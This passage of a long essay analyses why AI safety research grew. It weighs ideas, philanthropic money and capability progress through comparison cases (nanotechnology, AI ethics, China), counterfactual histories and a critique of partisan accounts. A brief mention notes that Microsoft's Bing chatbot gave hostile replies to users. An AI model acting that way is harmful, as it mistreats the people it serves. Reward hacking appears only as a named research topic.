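The comparison shows only that a field could grow without arguments about extinction and without Open Philanthropy as its main donor. AI ethics had arguments and donors too, so it isn't an example of a field growing without them. Besides capability progress, both fields drew on a fast-growing supply of machine learning students, who would have enlarged almost any topic in computing. AI ethics also had causes of its own, such as the public anger at technology companies after people learned in 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users.

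### China

Chinese scientists saw the same capability progress as Western ones and could read the same arguments, but Western charities find it hard to fund work in China. A foreign non-profit must either register an office there or work through a Chinese partner. If safety research grew there anyway, Western philanthropic money was not essential to that growth.

The best figures for China come from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and promotes AI safety. Its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted papers with substantial Chinese authorship on the safety of the most advanced models. There were an average of 6 a month for seven months from April 2023, and nearly 15 a month for the next six. Concordia later counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains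 Unclear* (2026). The monthly count thus rose more than ninefold in three years, close to the tenfold rise in safety papers at the three big conferences between 2023 and 2026.

The match is looser than it looks, because a single month can be unusual and the conference count includes Chinese papers too. Concordia's 2024 count also excluded safety papers about smaller models, so safety researchers already in the field who switched to large models would appear as growth.

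Chinese institutions hosted most of this work. Of the 28 key research groups in Concordia's 2026 report, 20 were at universities, and the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, co-authored about one paper in ten. In 2024 the Shanghai and Beijing governments each set up a laboratory for AI safety and governance, and at least three government-backed institutes published tests for the risks of advanced models, according to Concordia's review of that year in *AI Safety in China*. The number of papers therefore grew with little Western philanthropy, but the state paid for much of the research.

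Independent safety research has done much worse. EconoTimes cites Nick Corvino, who wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers have "basically no money" and few established full-time jobs. Chinese donors gave about 14.6 billion yuan (roughly $2 billion) to scientific research in 2023, but nobody has worked out how much of that, if any, went to AI safety.

Chinese companies also seem to do little safety work. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate that each of the main companies has only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and reducing harm. They run a Chinese safety community and were asking for donations, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that nine leading companies had published safety results for just 31 of 857 models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI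 firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), though the companies may have tested others privately.

China therefore has many safety papers and few independent safety jobs. In the West, too, the role of donors is easier to see in the early profession than in the later papers. Philanthropy may matter more for full-time jobs outside universities and companies than for papers, which professors can write on a university salary. But Chinese law would make independent organisations difficult to run even with plenty of money, so the shortage of jobs doesn't clearly show what effect donors have.

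Chinese researchers took some of their arguments for AI safety from abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traces China's counterpart to the British AI Safety Institute to a few scientists who took up the subject in the late 2010s. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park later gave their concern legitimacy. Leading Chinese and Western researchers have met five times since October 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Concordia's 2024 report describes researchers in China trying to improve Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a set of written principles. China is therefore not a fully independent case for comparison, a difficulty known as Galton's problem. Western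 donors may have helped Chinese research grow without sending any money to China, by funding ideas that Chinese scientists then used.

Capability progress and deployment appear to explain much of the timing of AI safety's growth in China. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, a Carnegie Council podcast interview, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia said that discussion of the safety of the most advanced systems took off in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch. In April 2025 China's top leaders held a study session on AI development and safety. Concordia's *AI Safety in China #20* suggests that the session may have reflected the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw spread so widely that the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about its dangers. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the phrase drew more than a million views on the social network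 RedNote.

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese policy has moved back and forth between control and growth, depending on how strong the government thought the country's technology and economy were. The usual Chinese term for AI safety also covers AI security, and Concordia found in 2024 that industry associations' projects under that heading were mostly about content and data. China Media Project's *How China sees AI safety* (2025) warns that the Communist Party's political goals shape what the state regards as safe. A rise in "AI safety" activity in China can therefore include censorship, which has little to do with losing control of machines.

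Fear of losing control of AI has had a mixed reception in China. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a common view that such warnings are remote and Western, and that the state could simply shut down a dangerous system. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that the risk was real but called it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* notes that by September 2026 China's AI regulator was also drawing attention to the risk. Chinese and Western officials had seen much the same AI progress, so that progress alone cannot explain why they ranked the danger so differently.

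### The cases side by side

| | Developed arguments | Committed donors | Visible technical progress | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI safety, mainly in the West** | Yes, from the 2000s | Yes, with large grants from 2015 | Yes, especially from 2012 | A paid profession, then many papers |
| **Nanotechnology risk** | Yes, from 1986 | A few, giving little | Not towards self-copying machines | A small circle of advocates, and a separate field studying particles |
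| **AI ethics** | Yes, from the 1990s | Yes, mostly different ones, from 2017 | Yes, along with wide deployment | A conference, institutes and many papers |
| **AI safety in China** | Yes, partly imported | Few private donors, but state funding | Yes | Many papers, few independent jobs |

Nanotechnology risk is the only row without the relevant progress, and the only one in which no sizeable field formed around the original fear. That favours the progress explanation, but the row also differs from the others in other ways. Ideas could explain the difference, because Drexler's argument was arguably weaker: leading chemists disputed its premise, and he later withdrew part of it. Money could explain it too, since no donor spent as much on nanotechnology risk as Open Philanthropy spent on AI, and nobody knows what a large grant programme would have achieved.

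Every case in the table includes well-developed arguments about risk, so the table can't show what effect money and capability progress would have had without them. Testing that would require a technology that advanced quickly before anyone had worked out how it might go badly wrong.

Muehlhauser's account of neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics, suggests how prepared ideas and outside events can work together. The economist Friedrich Hayek and his allies spent decades developing their ideas and recruiting academics and journalists. When high inflation and unemployment discredited the dominant economic theory in the 1970s, they had an alternative ready. ChatGPT may have helped AI safety in the way that crisis helped them. But Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for neoliberalism's success may be that its policies suited big business and the rich, who could pay to spread them.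 People still disagree about whether ideas, money or outside events mattered most, even though this history is well documented.

China may soon provide a better test of how money affects the field's growth. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving was looking for grantmakers with a background in China, according to a job notice in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. If its grants reach Chinese researchers, and full-time safety jobs multiply while the number of papers keeps growing at the same rate as before, that would support the view that philanthropy does more to build a profession than to produce papers. Concordia already counts the papers, but someone would need to start counting the jobs before the grants begin.

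## Evidence from counterfactual histories

Nanotechnology and AI ethics differ from AI safety in many ways, whereas an imagined history of AI safety can change one thing, such as a single donor's decision, and keep everything else the same. But nobody can observe how that history would have turned out, so people tend to imagine one that suits the explanation they already hold.

### Rules for imagining the past

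Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six tests to separate serious cases from idle ones. University of Turku's *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020) goes through them in turn:

- Say exactly what changes and which result is in question, and change one cause at a time.
- Make sure that the principles linking the change to the result are consistent with each other and with the change.
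- Alter as few well-established facts as possible. Napoleon should not get missiles.
- Keep to well-established theory.
- Keep to well-established statistical patterns.
- Work out what else would be true if the linking principles were right, and check it against further evidence.

The consistency test is easy to fail without noticing. The economic historian Robert Fogel claimed that the 19th-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways. A supporter might add that Americans would have invented the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that predicts cars 50 years early should predict railways too. The same objection applies to anyone who imagines AI's history without a particular person or technique and then assumes that society would quickly invent whatever it lacked.

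Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, doubts that history can meet all these standards, because political science has no established laws for an imagined past to obey. He also warns against long chains of events. If a claim needs five steps and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all five happening is about 3%.

Changing one event in history also has side effects. Suppose Richard Nixon had won the presidency in 1960. He was more hawkish than John F. Kennedy, so he might have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But he might also have sent troops to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961 and overthrown Fidel Castro, in which case there would have been no missiles to bomb.

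The wording of a question about inevitability affects the answer. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban crisis became inevitable, and also when every more violent outcome became impossible. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the experts saw much more room for chance when they thought about the violent alternatives. People who know AI safety well would probably do the same if someone asked them when the field's success became certain and when its failure became impossible.

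### Without Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Suppose that around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom had both chosen subjects unrelated to AI. This change is clear and small, since young men often choose different careers. The publisher's page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, credits him with having "sparked early scientific research on the problem". Publishers praise their authors, but this claim is specific enough to examine.

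Others had made much of Yudkowsky and Bostrom's case before the two were born. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure we gave it the purpose we really want. In his 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case for what became known as instrumental convergence, and added that machines would resist changes to their goals.

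The sociologist Robert Merton argued that this kind of repetition is normal in science. He called discoveries that several people make independently "multiples", as when Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus. These discoveries may be nearly simultaneous, or a scientist may unknowingly repeat one made years before. If discoveries depend mainly on what a whole generation knows, removing two thinkers should delay an idea without preventing it.

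Two other patterns that Merton described make Yudkowsky and Bostrom look more replaceable than they were. *Adumbrationism* is finding faint anticipations of a new idea in old texts. Turing's remark about machines taking control was brief and proposed no research, and modern readers notice it because they already know the later argument. *Obliteration by incorporation* occurs when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. A student who works on reward hacking today may owe something to Yudkowsky without having read him.

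The ideas of Turing, Wiener and Good were available by 1965, but nobody set up an organisation to work on AI safety until 2000. This gap is evidence that the organisation's founders mattered. Anyone who thinks that somebody else would have founded one in 2000 has to explain why nobody did in 1975 or 1990. Computers may have been too weak in those years for the danger to seem worth studying, but that explanation gives some of the credit to capability progress.

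It is also hard to find anyone after 2000 who reached the same conclusions independently. In his paper, Omohundro thanks Yudkowsky for discussions. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had debated the Singularity Institute's ideas with Tallinn and Karnofsky in 2011. Stuart Russell is the best candidate, because he and Peter Norvig had already asked what would happen if AI research succeeded in the first edition of their textbook, published in 1995. But a later edition discussed Yudkowsky's work, so Russell knew of it before he published his own argument in 2014.

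Most of the ideas already existed, but when they would have been developed is less certain. Russell or someone like him would probably have developed them once deep learning began to succeed. Sustained work would then have started in the mid-2010s, more than a decade after Yudkowsky founded his institute.

The form of the ideas might have changed most. A field that began in computer science departments might have treated the problem as a branch of control engineering or software reliability and focused less on human extinction. It would also have had weaker links to effective altruism. In *The end is nigh*, Alton calls Yudkowsky a key thinker behind that movement. Bostrom gave it one of its main arguments for preventing extinction, that vast numbers of people could live in the future. Without that argument, Open Philanthropy might have had much less reason to fund the work. Removing the two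 thinkers would therefore probably have removed some of the money as well, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of their ideas.

### Without the large early donors

Changing Karnofsky's opinion is enough to remove the largest donor, Open Philanthropy, from the history. He rejected the Singularity Institute's case in 2012, and it is easy to imagine him still unconvinced in 2016 and Open Philanthropy spending the money on other causes. Removing Elon Musk as well would change much more, because he also helped start OpenAI.

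The next step is to ask who could have taken Open Philanthropy's place. Lebow recommends this approach for political leaders. He says historians who want to judge how much Mikhail Gorbachev contributed to the end of the Cold War should study the other men who might have led the Soviet Union in 1985 and work out what each would have done.

The investor Peter Thiel was an obvious alternative donor. By 2009 he had given the Singularity Institute more than $100,000, according to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009). At the Institute's conference that year, The New Atlantis reported, he said it was natural to get on board and "save the world" once he found out about the "Singularity", the moment when machine intelligence overtakes our own. More than 800 people attended, and a weekend ticket cost $498. If everyone had paid that price, sales would have come to about $400,000, though some people presumably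 got in free and the Institute had to pay for the event. So private money and a paying audience existed before Open Philanthropy took an interest. But the programme included anti-ageing research and predictions about human-machine fusion, and many ticket buyers may have had no wish to fund safety research.

The effect of removing a donor depends on the *replacement rate*, the share of its giving that others would have supplied. According to Stephen McAleese's figures for 2024, Open Philanthropy contributed $63.6 million of a total of $111.2 million. Without Open Philanthropy, the total would have been $47.6 million if other donors had replaced none of its giving, and $79.4 million if they had replaced half. Both totals assume that the other donors would have kept up their existing donations. They might have given less, because Open Philanthropy had paid for many of the organisations and researchers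 that they supported.

Other funders were probably least likely to have replaced a donor's money in the field's early years, when no other foundation of similar size had a programme on AI risk. The early donors' largest effect may therefore have been to get the field started sooner.

If the field had begun in 2023, it would have lacked experienced people. McAleese counted about 300 technical researchers in 2022, many of them at donor-funded charities. Training replacements would have taken years, and governments would have had fewer specialists to hire. In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute chose Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety, nine years after he won a Future of Life Institute grant. The field would also have had fewer organisations able to respond quickly, as the Center for AI Safety did when it published its statement on extinction six months after ChatGPT came out.

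A field that started late would still have had capable chatbots to study and salaries from the companies that make them. It would probably also have had Geoffrey Hinton's warning, since he said AI systems had changed his mind. Most of the recent growth in conference papers came from authors with no visible link to the field's funders, so the number of papers might have caught up within a few years. Independent institutes and training programmes would probably have taken longer to catch up.

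Lebow cites Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker, historians of the Spanish Armada, who think that with better luck Spain could have landed an army in 1588 and conquered England. But they also think England would soon have freed itself, because the next Spanish king was much less capable. The effects of even a large change can fade, and the effects of losing the early donors might have faded too. By 2035 the number of safety researchers might have been much the same with or without them.

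### With AI stalled at its 2012 level

The answer depends on why progress stalled in this imagined past. If neural networks had met some fundamental limit, sensible people would have concluded that dangerous AI was further away, and the arguments for urgent work would have weakened too. In a cleaner version, investors lost interest after 2012 and research slowed for lack of money, much as it had in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and late 1980s. The old arguments would then be about as good as before, but there would be no AlphaGo or GPT-3.

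Karnofsky's own account is that Open Philanthropy would probably still have funded the field, though at a lower priority. AI Impacts' spending figures give a rough estimate of the field's size if each person costs $150,000 a year, including an office and support staff. The $1.75 million spent in 2014 would pay for about 12 people, the $10.5 million forecast for 2017 would pay for 70, and twice that would pay for 140. McAleese counted about 1,100 people in 2025. The 2017 forecast already reflects several years of impressive AI, so it may overestimate how large the field would have been without them. But one very rich enthusiast could have made the field much larger. In 2015 the investor Yuri Milner promised $100 million over ten years to search for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations, although decades of earlier searches had found none.

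Without much progress in AI capabilities, a field of perhaps a hundred people could still have lasted a long time, given enough money and conviction. Growth to thousands seems much less likely. AI companies would have had few products to make safe, and ministers would have had little reason to act. The researchers who told Vael Gates that they wanted to see the problem in current systems first would have had very few examples.

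In a 2011 interview about AI risk, which TIME recalled in a later profile of him, Legg made a prediction that bears on this imagined past. He wanted much more money spent on the problem, but he thought the biggest obstacle was cultural and that extra money alone was unlikely to help much. He expected serious study of the risks to remain on the fringe until AI progress led people to expect human-level machines within their lifetimes.

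Most claims about counterfactual histories come from people who already know what happened. Legg made his prediction a year before deep learning's breakthrough, and later events largely fit it, which is the kind of check Tetlock and Belkin ask for. But it is only one prediction, and its claim about money remains untested because donations and capabilities grew together.

### Safety advocates and the AI companies

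People who worried about AI helped start three of the companies that produced much of the progress in AI. The counterfactual histories so far leave this out, because in them AI progress goes ahead regardless of what safety advocates do.

TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026) summarizes an interview with Mallaby, a journalist who has written a book about DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. According to the summary, Hassabis met Legg at a lecture on AI safety. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms ruled out weapons and required independent oversight of any human-level AI. Alton writes that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

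Musk did not trust Google to control such a technology, and in 2015 he joined Sam Altman and others in founding OpenAI as a non-profit alternative. In February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. He wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, had helped DeepMind find funding, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, presents the post as a reply to Yudkowsky's attacks on the industry, so Altman may have exaggerated to tease him. But as a co-founder, Altman was in a good position to know why OpenAI was started.

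Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety, and their new company may have affected when ChatGPT was released. According to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Mallaby's book, OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had built one but was holding it back.

Even if Yudkowsky had never written about AI, a popular chatbot might still have appeared by the end of 2022. For that not to happen, at least three things would have had to be true: DeepMind found no other first funder, Musk and Altman started no laboratory, and no other company released a similar product in time. If each had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. Without his writing, chatbots would more plausibly have been delayed than never developed.

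### Training from human feedback

Safety research also contributed a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers from an AI system and pick the better one. A second system learns to predict their choices and scores new answers. The first system then learns by trial and error to produce answers with high scores. This lets developers train a system towards qualities such as helpfulness, which people can recognise but cannot easily define in code.

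Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he says he saw it as a first step towards harder problems, such as supervising machines whose work people cannot easily check. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought collecting so many human judgements would be impractical. OpenAI finished its first project applying RLHF to language models in 2019 and later used it in its products.

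A critic who replied to Christiano's post argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that safety researchers had therefore helped to start a commercial race. He estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success owed more to its free, convenient chat window. He thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF, and that others would have adopted RLHF once it became commercially important.

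The critic offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a test of that claim. It came out in February 2023, apparently without RLHF, and became notorious for hostile replies to users. He concluded that the cheaper method did not give a usable product. But nobody outside Microsoft knew exactly how the company had trained the chatbot, and another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic estimated total investment in AI at between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, very powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, so even his estimate was less than four months. Christiano also guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had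 brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He had an interest in a low figure, and none of these numbers comes from a formal model.

### Would others have done the same?

OpenAI thought it had rivals close behind. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022, which became public in a lawsuit between Musk and Altman. Altman wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI was known for its image generator. Altman added that the release would make it harder for new competitors to raise money. The email concerns a different product from ChatGPT, but it is good evidence of the competition OpenAI felt, because Altman wrote it privately, two months before ChatGPT existed.

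Google could have released a chatbot first, but TBPN Digest reports that the company held back partly because it expected the public to be less tolerant of a tool that makes things up. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and AI safety contributed nothing to the deep learning breakthrough of 2012. Those advances would probably have led to a popular chatbot within a few years.

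However, some of the rivals existed because of the same worries. Anthropic had a chatbot ready because people concerned about safety had founded the company, and several of them had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Christiano named John Schulman's team at OpenAI as one that would have developed RLHF without him, but the critic replied that Schulman cared about safety too. If safety concerns had never influenced these people, there would have been fewer close competitors. The best evidence that others would soon have done the same therefore comes from companies with few ties to the field, such as Meta and the main Chinese developers.

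If AI safety's share of conference papers depends entirely on AI progress and grows by 37% a year, as it did most recently, then a 4-week delay in AI would lower the share on any given date by about 2%, a 16-week delay by about 9%, and a one-year delay by about 27%. On either side's figures, then, the release of ChatGPT made only a small difference to the field's size by speeding up later AI. The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI could have made a much larger difference if it sped up AI by a year or more, but nobody has a good estimate of that.

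This history means that the causal diagram of ideas, progress, money and researchers needs an arrow from early safety ideas to later AI progress. A statistical study that held progress fixed would therefore underestimate the ideas' contribution to the field's growth, because it would leave out their effects through DeepMind, OpenAI and RLHF. Yudkowsky would not welcome some of that credit, since he wanted to prevent the race that Altman thanked him for helping to start.

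## How advocates of each explanation choose their evidence

People's explanations of AI safety's growth usually match their opinion of the field. Critics tend to say that donors built it, which makes the concern look bought. Long-standing members tend to credit the arguments, which they were among the first to accept. Scientists who became worried after ChatGPT tend to credit progress in AI capabilities, which makes both their earlier calm and their present alarm look reasonable. A convenient explanation can still be correct. But people also choose where their history starts, which events to include and how to measure growth, and these choices can determine their conclusion in advance.

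### Accounts that follow the money

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Politico also listed grants to think tanks, including $97 million over several years for a Georgetown University centre and $15.5 million for the RAND Corporation in spring 2023.

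These facts show that the donors had access, but not that they had influence. The article's best evidence of influence is that Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, said he had shared a plan for licensing AI developers with about 40 congressional staff. Two senators later proposed licensing. But Politico doesn't show that they got the idea from Alstott, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had also been urging Congress to adopt licensing. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows, and one of the three senators said his fellow worked mainly on biotechnology.

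The article never mentions ChatGPT or GPT-4, so it can't explain why Congress was working on AI laws in 2023 and not in 2019, when Open Philanthropy's first $55 million helped launch the Georgetown centre. It does give one cause besides money. Both supporters and critics told Politico that the network had grown because Congress had so few staff who understood technology.

The accusation became stronger when others repeated it. Politico quoted critics who called the arrangement hidden, but Politico took many of its facts from Horizon's own website. Within days, a Fortune newsletter (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

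Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and persistent critic of the field, covers a longer period. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she uses public grant records to argue that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars on AI extinction risk since 2014. But she begins her account of the panic with the releases of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and says a turning point came when a *New York Times* columnist published his disturbing conversation with Bing. By her account, donors had been giving for most of a decade before a few months of chatbots set off the panic. She does not mention Hinton or Bengio, who both said that AI systems had changed their minds.

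Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres begin their account much earlier. They coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to transcend human limits), rationalism and effective altruism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their 2024 paper as tracing these movements to the eugenics of the 19th and 20th centuries. They argue that talk of safety lets companies avoid responsibility for harms their products already cause.

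Critics often cite the paper when they argue that billionaires built AI safety, but Gebru and Torres were asking a different question. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an answer to how artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a dominant goal of AI research. Gebru and Torres also name a set of ideas as the main cause, and say these ideas then attracted money. Gebru (2022) had made a similar argument in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, which blamed effective altruism's ideology for driving AI research and creating a race to build harmful systems.

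Gebru and Torres say that current and former billionaires have given tens of billions of dollars to the TESCREAL movements, at least forty times Weiss-Blatt's figure for AI risk. Their list includes Moskovitz and Tallinn, who fund AI safety, but also the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has helped pay for a campaign against state AI rules. Because the total covers both sides of that dispute, it doesn't show how much money went to safety.

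By 2025 critics were using money to explain public opinion of AI as well as the growth of AI safety. According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. He cited Weiss-Blatt's research. Her records can show that donors paid for warnings, but not that the warnings made people distrust AI. Many people who distrusted it had other reasons, such as their jobs, privacy or electricity bills.

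A related charge is *regulatory capture*, in which a company gets the government to write rules that suit it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported accusations that safety campaigners were promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. The suspicion has some basis, because Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in the company. Anthropic said that every AI company, including itself, needs more scrutiny. In 2023 Moskovitz had promised to put any profit from his investment back into philanthropy, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Clark's remark counts against the theory that Anthropic wanted licences to keep rivals out, but it is weak evidence about the rules the company supports now.

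### Accounts that credit ideas or progress

The journalist Tom Chivers wrote about the rationalists, the online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing, in *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019). The book came out before ChatGPT, so it could not exaggerate ChatGPT's importance, though it also could not show how far the arguments would have spread without ChatGPT. Katja Grace's history begins in 2009 and includes the 2013 debate that moved an audience towards extinction risk. Such early stories barely mention grants because there were almost none.

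Some effective altruists described the events of 2023 as a success for their arguments. Weiss-Blatt quotes Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours as saying that fears of extinction from AI had "largely won the public debate". Winning a debate suggests that people heard both sides and found one more convincing, but many of them had also just used a chatbot for the first time, which may have influenced their views.

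Accounts that credit progress usually start in 2022 or 2023 and measure growth by the eminent people who changed their minds, most often Hinton and Bengio. Safety organisations also present their decisions as responses to events, as Coefficient Giving did when it gave the speed of AI progress as a main reason for spending more in 2026. The typical AI researcher was no more worried in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one, but a list of famous converts leaves out people who saw GPT-4 and stayed calm, so it suggests that anyone who paid attention would have become worried.

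In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues combine several causes. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and trace it to the early 2000s. They study its forecasts and research as well as its forums and prizes. A student might read *Superintelligence* with a campus group, join the forums and then take a job at an AI company. Arguments, friends and donors all help at different points in such a career, so there may be no good way to say which of them recruited the student.

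In a 2024 interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said she thought ChatGPT had made people on the fringes of the community suddenly very concerned. She also said that AI safety would not have reached such wide public attention without hundreds of millions of dollars from its philanthropies. In Mackie's terms, she treats money as a necessary part of the set of conditions that produced the attention. Her research shows how the community works but doesn't compare it with a similar community that lacked money, so it can't test her claim about money.

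Two of her other observations don't fit the picture of a paid campaign. She found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest", and she said that those who want to stop AI development altogether are not particularly well funded. If donors had simply paid for the alarm, one would expect the most alarmed people to have the most money. Effective altruists have noticed this lack of funding too. In a forum discussion, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one commenter cited a campaigner's complaint that many of the movement's institutions don't want to fund public advocacy for a pause because it could reduce their influence.

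| Account | Where it starts | How it measures growth | What it can't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Politico** | Donors' grants and investments from 2016 | Fellows and grants in Washington | Why Congress took up AI in 2023 |
| **Weiss-Blatt** | Donations from 2014, then the chatbots of 2022 | Dollars and headlines | Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds |
| **Gebru and Torres** | 19th-century eugenics | Billionaires' support for seven movements | How much of the money went to safety |
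| **Grace** | A small group in 2009 | People persuaded | Why most of the growth came later |
| **Bengio** | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | His own change of mind | Why many colleagues were no more worried than before |
| **Ahmed and colleagues** | Online communities of the early 2000s | The community's reach and institutions | How large it would be without its donors |

### The politics of 2023, told three ways

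Political attention to AI safety rose so quickly in 2023 that advocates of all three explanations cite the year as evidence. They mostly agree about what happened but disagree about whether each event shows the influence of ideas, money or capability progress.

| Event | Money | Ideas | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT's release, November 2022** | A trigger for a campaign that donors had already paid for | A sign that old predictions had been reasonable | The reason people started to care |
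| **The statement on extinction, May 2023** | The work of a group with $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy | The moment scientists publicly accepted the argument | A warning from experts who had seen the new systems |
| **US senators' work on AI laws, summer and autumn 2023** | The result of donor-funded fellows and think tanks | Evidence that lawmakers found the case convincing | A response to a technology their voters were using |
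| **Britain's taskforce and institute** | A project that people close to effective altruism came to dominate | Proof that years of thinking had produced usable advice | A decision made within months of ChatGPT |

Most of these descriptions are compatible. The Center for AI Safety had a large grant, which helps to explain why it was ready to collect signatures for its statement. Hinton signed after a language model changed his mind, so AI progress helps to explain why he was willing to sign.

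The grants to Washington think tanks are a better test of whether money alone could have put AI at the top of Congress's agenda. Open Philanthropy gave the Georgetown centre $55 million around 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, which left a few years for this to happen before ChatGPT. But in October 2023 Matsakis (2023) wrote in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that AI had become one of the hottest topics in Congress since ChatGPT's release. She dated the interest from the product even though her article was about the donors, and most of the new think tanks she described had links to effective altruism.

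Money and ideas better explain what politicians did with that interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher who attended a Senate forum that September, told Politico that the donors' network was far better organised than people who wanted rules against bias, misinformation and invasions of privacy. Those people had evidence of harm from systems already in use. A group of civil rights organisations held its own briefing in Congress the same month, but Raji thought it was outmatched. If she was right, Congress might have spent as much time on AI with the same chatbots but without Open Philanthropy, and less of that time on extinction.

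Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that rationalists and effective altruists shaped the public discussion of AI risk, and that journalists should have told their readers so. It also dates the surge in frightening headlines to seven months after ChatGPT's launch. These communities had been offering journalists the same quotations for years, but editors wanted many more of them once their readers had tried ChatGPT.

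### Donors on both sides

If donations discredit a cause, they also discredit much of the opposition to AI safety rules. Both sides used super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, in the 2026 American elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the largest AI network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors. A rival network, Public First, soon formed to support tighter regulation. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42% of it for or against one congressional candidate in New York.

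*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a campaign by industry donors to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who promote them. Sacks complained about the other side's billionaires, then started an AI super PAC himself.

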